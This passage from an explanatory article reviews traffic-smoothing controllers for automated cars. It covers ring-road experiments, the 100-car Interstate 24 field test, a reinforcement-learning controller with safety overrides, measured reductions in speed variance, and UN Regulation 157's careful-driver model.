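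A full-size car has also learned by trial and error on a real road. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), an electric car practised staying in lane on a 250-metre stretch. A safety driver took over whenever it left the lane and could not recover, then returned it to the centre for the next attempt. The car learned the task in a few trials. Mistakes in car-following are harder to correct this way because they can end in a collision with the vehicle ahead.

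### One controlled car among human drivers

The ring-road experiments of Stern and colleagues show that hand-built rules can damp stop-and-go waves without any learning. After a wave had formed, one car among 21 or 22 switched from ordinary human driving to a wave-damping strategy. A trained driver steered it throughout. The other drivers had instructions to follow safely but close any gaps, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves.

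The three experiments used FollowerStopper, a trained human driver holding a target speed, and PI with saturation. Each cell in the table compares traffic just before the strategy changed with the best period afterward. Speed variation is the standard deviation of speed across all cars and times.

| Strategy of the controlled car | Speed variation | Fuel per 100 km | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
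| FollowerStopper | 3.31 to 0.64 m/s | 24.6 to 14.1 litres | 1,827 to 2,085 |
| Trained human driver | 2.36 to 1.19 m/s | 21.8 to 17.0 litres | 1,828 to 2,008 |
| PI with saturation | 3.85 to 1.74 m/s | 29.0 to 20.9 litres | 1,755 to 1,711 |

FollowerStopper did best, but an outside observer had to set its desired speed. At 7.5 m/s it almost eliminated the wave. At 8 m/s the controlled car drove faster than the traffic around it, and a wave returned. When the observer restored the 7.5 m/s setting, speed variation fell only to 1.14 m/s, compared with 0.64 m/s the first time, so the same controller at the same setting can give quite different results within a few minutes.

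PI with saturation more than halved the speed variation without outside information. The human driver achieved nearly as large a reduction, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from driving at a steady average speed. The PI test lasted just over three minutes, or about four laps, during which a second wave formed and died out. Traffic flow remained about a fifth below its level before the first wave.

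The method of Sheng and colleagues starts from PI with saturation, so much of its smoothing may be available before any learning takes place.

### 100 cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, put 100 partially automated cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The automation controlled only speed, so drivers steered. The fleet covered 22,752 miles over five days.

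At least one Toyota in this fleet ran a hand-built controller during the test, although *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* describes learned controllers on all 100 vehicles. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a modular system that could run learned controllers, MPC or explicit formulas. The team could choose the next day's controller using data less than 24 hours old.

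The model of car determined how a controller could act:

- On the Toyota RAV4, it requested an acceleration. This bypassed the safety functions of the car's own cruise control, so the consortium had to add its own limits.
- On the Nissan Rogue and Cadillac XT5, it changed the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control, as a driver does with the buttons on the steering wheel. The factory system still computed the acceleration and kept its safety functions.

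*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes learned controllers for both interfaces. With the cruise-control interface, the learner sets the parameters of an existing controller, similar to the approach with learned time gaps discussed earlier. The factory system limits how quickly the learner can respond.

The speed planner, another hand-built part, ran on a central server. It estimated traffic speeds along the motorway and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. Its commercial traffic data arrived about three minutes late and averaged all lanes over segments of roughly half a mile. A traffic wave moving at 15 km/h travels 750 metres in three minutes, so the data could place it almost a whole segment from its true position. The cars also reported their speeds every second, which helped to correct this error.

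### How much freedom the learned policy had

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes one controller developed for this motorway. A PPO network takes as input the car's own speed, the gap to the car in front, that car's speed and the planner's target speeds at several points up to a kilometre ahead. It outputs an acceleration between −3 and +1.5 m/s². The network does not correct the output of a car-following formula, so this is not a residual policy.

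Two hand-written rules can override it. If the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds, whichever is longer, the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s². If a deliberately pessimistic time to collision falls to six seconds or less, it brakes at 3 m/s². The pessimistic calculation exaggerates the car's own speed:

closing speed = v·(1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_L

When both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the braking rule applies at gaps of up to 18 metres, so the network controls the following car at gaps between 18 and 120 metres. If the leader is travelling at 10 m/s and the follower at 15 m/s, the rule applies at gaps of up to 48 metres, so a follower 27 metres behind brakes at 3 m/s² whatever the network outputs.

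The braking rule would not prevent every collision. At 30 m/s it allows a gap of only 30 metres, and it cannot brake harder than 3 m/s². The follower in the earlier emergency example had the same braking limit and hit its leader despite starting 60 metres behind. If the leader stopped suddenly, the driver or the following car's other systems would have to prevent a collision.

Lichtlé and colleagues trained the network in a simulator that replays recorded drives from Interstate 24. One automated car followed the recorded car, with 24 IDM drivers behind it. The reward depended on the fuel use of the whole line, harsh acceleration, long gaps and use of the two overrides. Training took about six hours on 90 processors, and the team repeated it with four to eight random seeds per configuration because some runs got stuck in poor solutions. Starting from a hand-built controller might have made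 those runs more reliable, but the team did not test this.

Jang and colleagues simulated the controller selected for the road test, which combined one learned policy for low speeds with another for high speeds. When 4 per cent of the cars were automated, the simulated traffic used over 15 per cent less fuel on drives with many stop-and-go waves. The table gives ranges because they used two versions of the speed planner. All changes are relative to traffic without automated cars.

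| Simulated traffic | Fuel per mile | Vehicles per hour | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | −3% | +15% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | −17% to −23% | +2% to +3% | −2% |
| Free flow | 0% | +2% | 0% |

Used alone in free-flowing traffic, the low-speed policy reduced fuel use by 25 to 29 per cent, partly by driving 28 to 34 per cent more slowly. The reward had produced a policy that few motorists would accept on an open road, so the team needed a second one.

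Conditions in the simulations were also probably more favourable than those on the road. In the simulations, 4 per cent of cars were automated, whereas the consortium expected 1 to 3 per cent in the field test. Lichtlé and colleagues found that smoothing weakened when simulated drivers could change lanes into the gaps left by automated cars.

### The measured effect on traffic

In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) measured how one of the 100 cars affected the traffic behind it. The car, a Toyota, ran a hand-built controller with no learned part. At each moment, the controller computed three accelerations and applied the lowest. The first kept the Toyota slow enough to stop safely if the car ahead braked hard, the second moved it towards a steady target speed, and the third was based on anticipated changes in the speed of the car ahead,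 so that the Toyota could respond gently.

A driver and a researcher were on board. The automation could engage only above 20 mph and could disengage after a close cut-in or hard braking by the vehicle ahead. If it disengaged and traffic was likely to stay slow, the driver followed the controller's commands by hand, with help from the researcher's screen. The result may therefore include some of this manual driving.

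The motorway's 276 cameras recorded the paths of all the surrounding vehicles. Hayat and colleagues analysed how the car passed through a single wave and compared the variance of speeds behind the car with that ahead of it. Each row in the table includes all vehicles in the lane within the stated distance behind the controlled car.

| Stretch behind the car | Compared with 1,400 m ahead | Compared with 400 m ahead |
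|---|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% | −71% |
| 400 m | −52% | −66% |
| 800 m | −41% | −59% |
| 1,000 m | −22% | −46% |
| 1,200 m | −11% | −38% |
| 1,400 m | +5% | −27% |

Their main result is the 52 per cent reduction in speed variance over 400 metres. The standard deviation fell by less, from 4.4 to 3.1 m/s, because variance squares the differences in speed. PI with saturation reduced speed variance on the ring by 80 per cent. Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car, more than twice the length of the ring. The paper's introduction gives a 50 per cent reduction for the whole 1.4 kilometres behind the car, but the table contradicts this.

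The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends heavily on which stretches of road the comparison includes. The analysis also covers only one wave, and waves can strengthen or weaken without any automated car. Another lane, which had no automated car, could serve as a check. Hayat and colleagues show that oscillations continued through that lane, but they do not calculate the same before-and-after figures for it. If variance there had also fallen by, say, 20 per cent, the controlled car would account for only part of the 52 per cent fall.

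They did not measure fuel use either. On the ring, Stern and colleagues read fuel consumption from every car. On a public road, the other drivers' cars aren't equipped for this, so researchers have to estimate fuel use from speed and acceleration with an energy model. The one Lichtlé and colleagues used in simulation represents only one type of Toyota on a flat road.

The evidence for the learned controllers is less direct. Before the large test, the consortium drove four cars with learned controllers on the same motorway. According to Jang and colleagues, the energy saving of about 11 per cent came from simulation, and replaying the recorded drives suggested that the cars behaved on the road much as they had in the simulator. That supports the simulator's model of the controlled car, but the simulated drivers behind that car still followed the IDM. In April 2026, *Physics-Informed Learning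 and Control for Mixed Autonomy Systems* (Fu, 2026) listed a paper on the 100-car test as under review at *Nature*, so a fuller analysis may follow.

### The missing comparison

None of these road tests compared the same learner with and without a hand-built starting controller. The ring experiments had no learner. The learned policies for Interstate 24 worked alongside a speed planner, safety rules and sometimes factory cruise control, but the consortium did not compare them with a version that learned a correction to a car-following formula. Good performance by such a policy could come from the network, the planner or the cruise control.

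Tests on small vehicles come closer. The Wisconsin robots ran with physics alone, a network alone, and the two combined, but without reinforcement learning. Trumpp and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a scaled racing car, which was faster when training began with a hand-built controller, but it drove without other traffic.

The consortium simulated another way to use a hand-built controller. Its expert received live traffic data from further down the road, and a network learned to imitate it using only what the car could sense. Over ten simulated scenarios, the expert cut energy use by 16.6 per cent, and the network cut it by 14.5 per cent without the live data. The network was not trained further with reinforcement learning, so the results do not show whether the expert would have helped a learner improve further.

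A useful road test would compare a hand-built controller alone, a network trained to correct that controller's output, and a second version of the network trained from a random start. Both versions would be trained with the same reward and amount of experience. Cars could switch between the three at random times over many days, so differences in traffic would tend to average out. The modular software and roadside cameras on Interstate 24 seem well suited to this test.

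### Driver models as a legal yardstick

Regulators use physics-based models for another purpose, to decide which collisions an automated car should be able to avoid. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system both steers and controls speed. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of lane entry is greater than

closing speed / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

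The rule also requires that the other vehicle's sideways movement be visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The first term of the time-to-collision threshold is the time at which steady braking at 6 m/s² would just prevent contact, and the second allows for a delay before the brakes take effect. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the threshold is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 metres. In the earlier cut-in example, the other vehicle is about 10 metres ahead halfway through its lane change, so under the regulation the car would be expected to avoid a collision.

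Guidance in the regulation also describes a model of a competent and careful human driver. The simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². A crash counts as preventable if this driver can avoid it. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the maximum speed for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h. It kept the careful-driver model and added an alternative model that can begin braking gently before a situation becomes critical.

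These models evaluate the car's observable behaviour, so the same cut-in test can apply to a hand-built, learned or combined controller. The test does not measure whether the car's braking grows into a wave among the vehicles behind.
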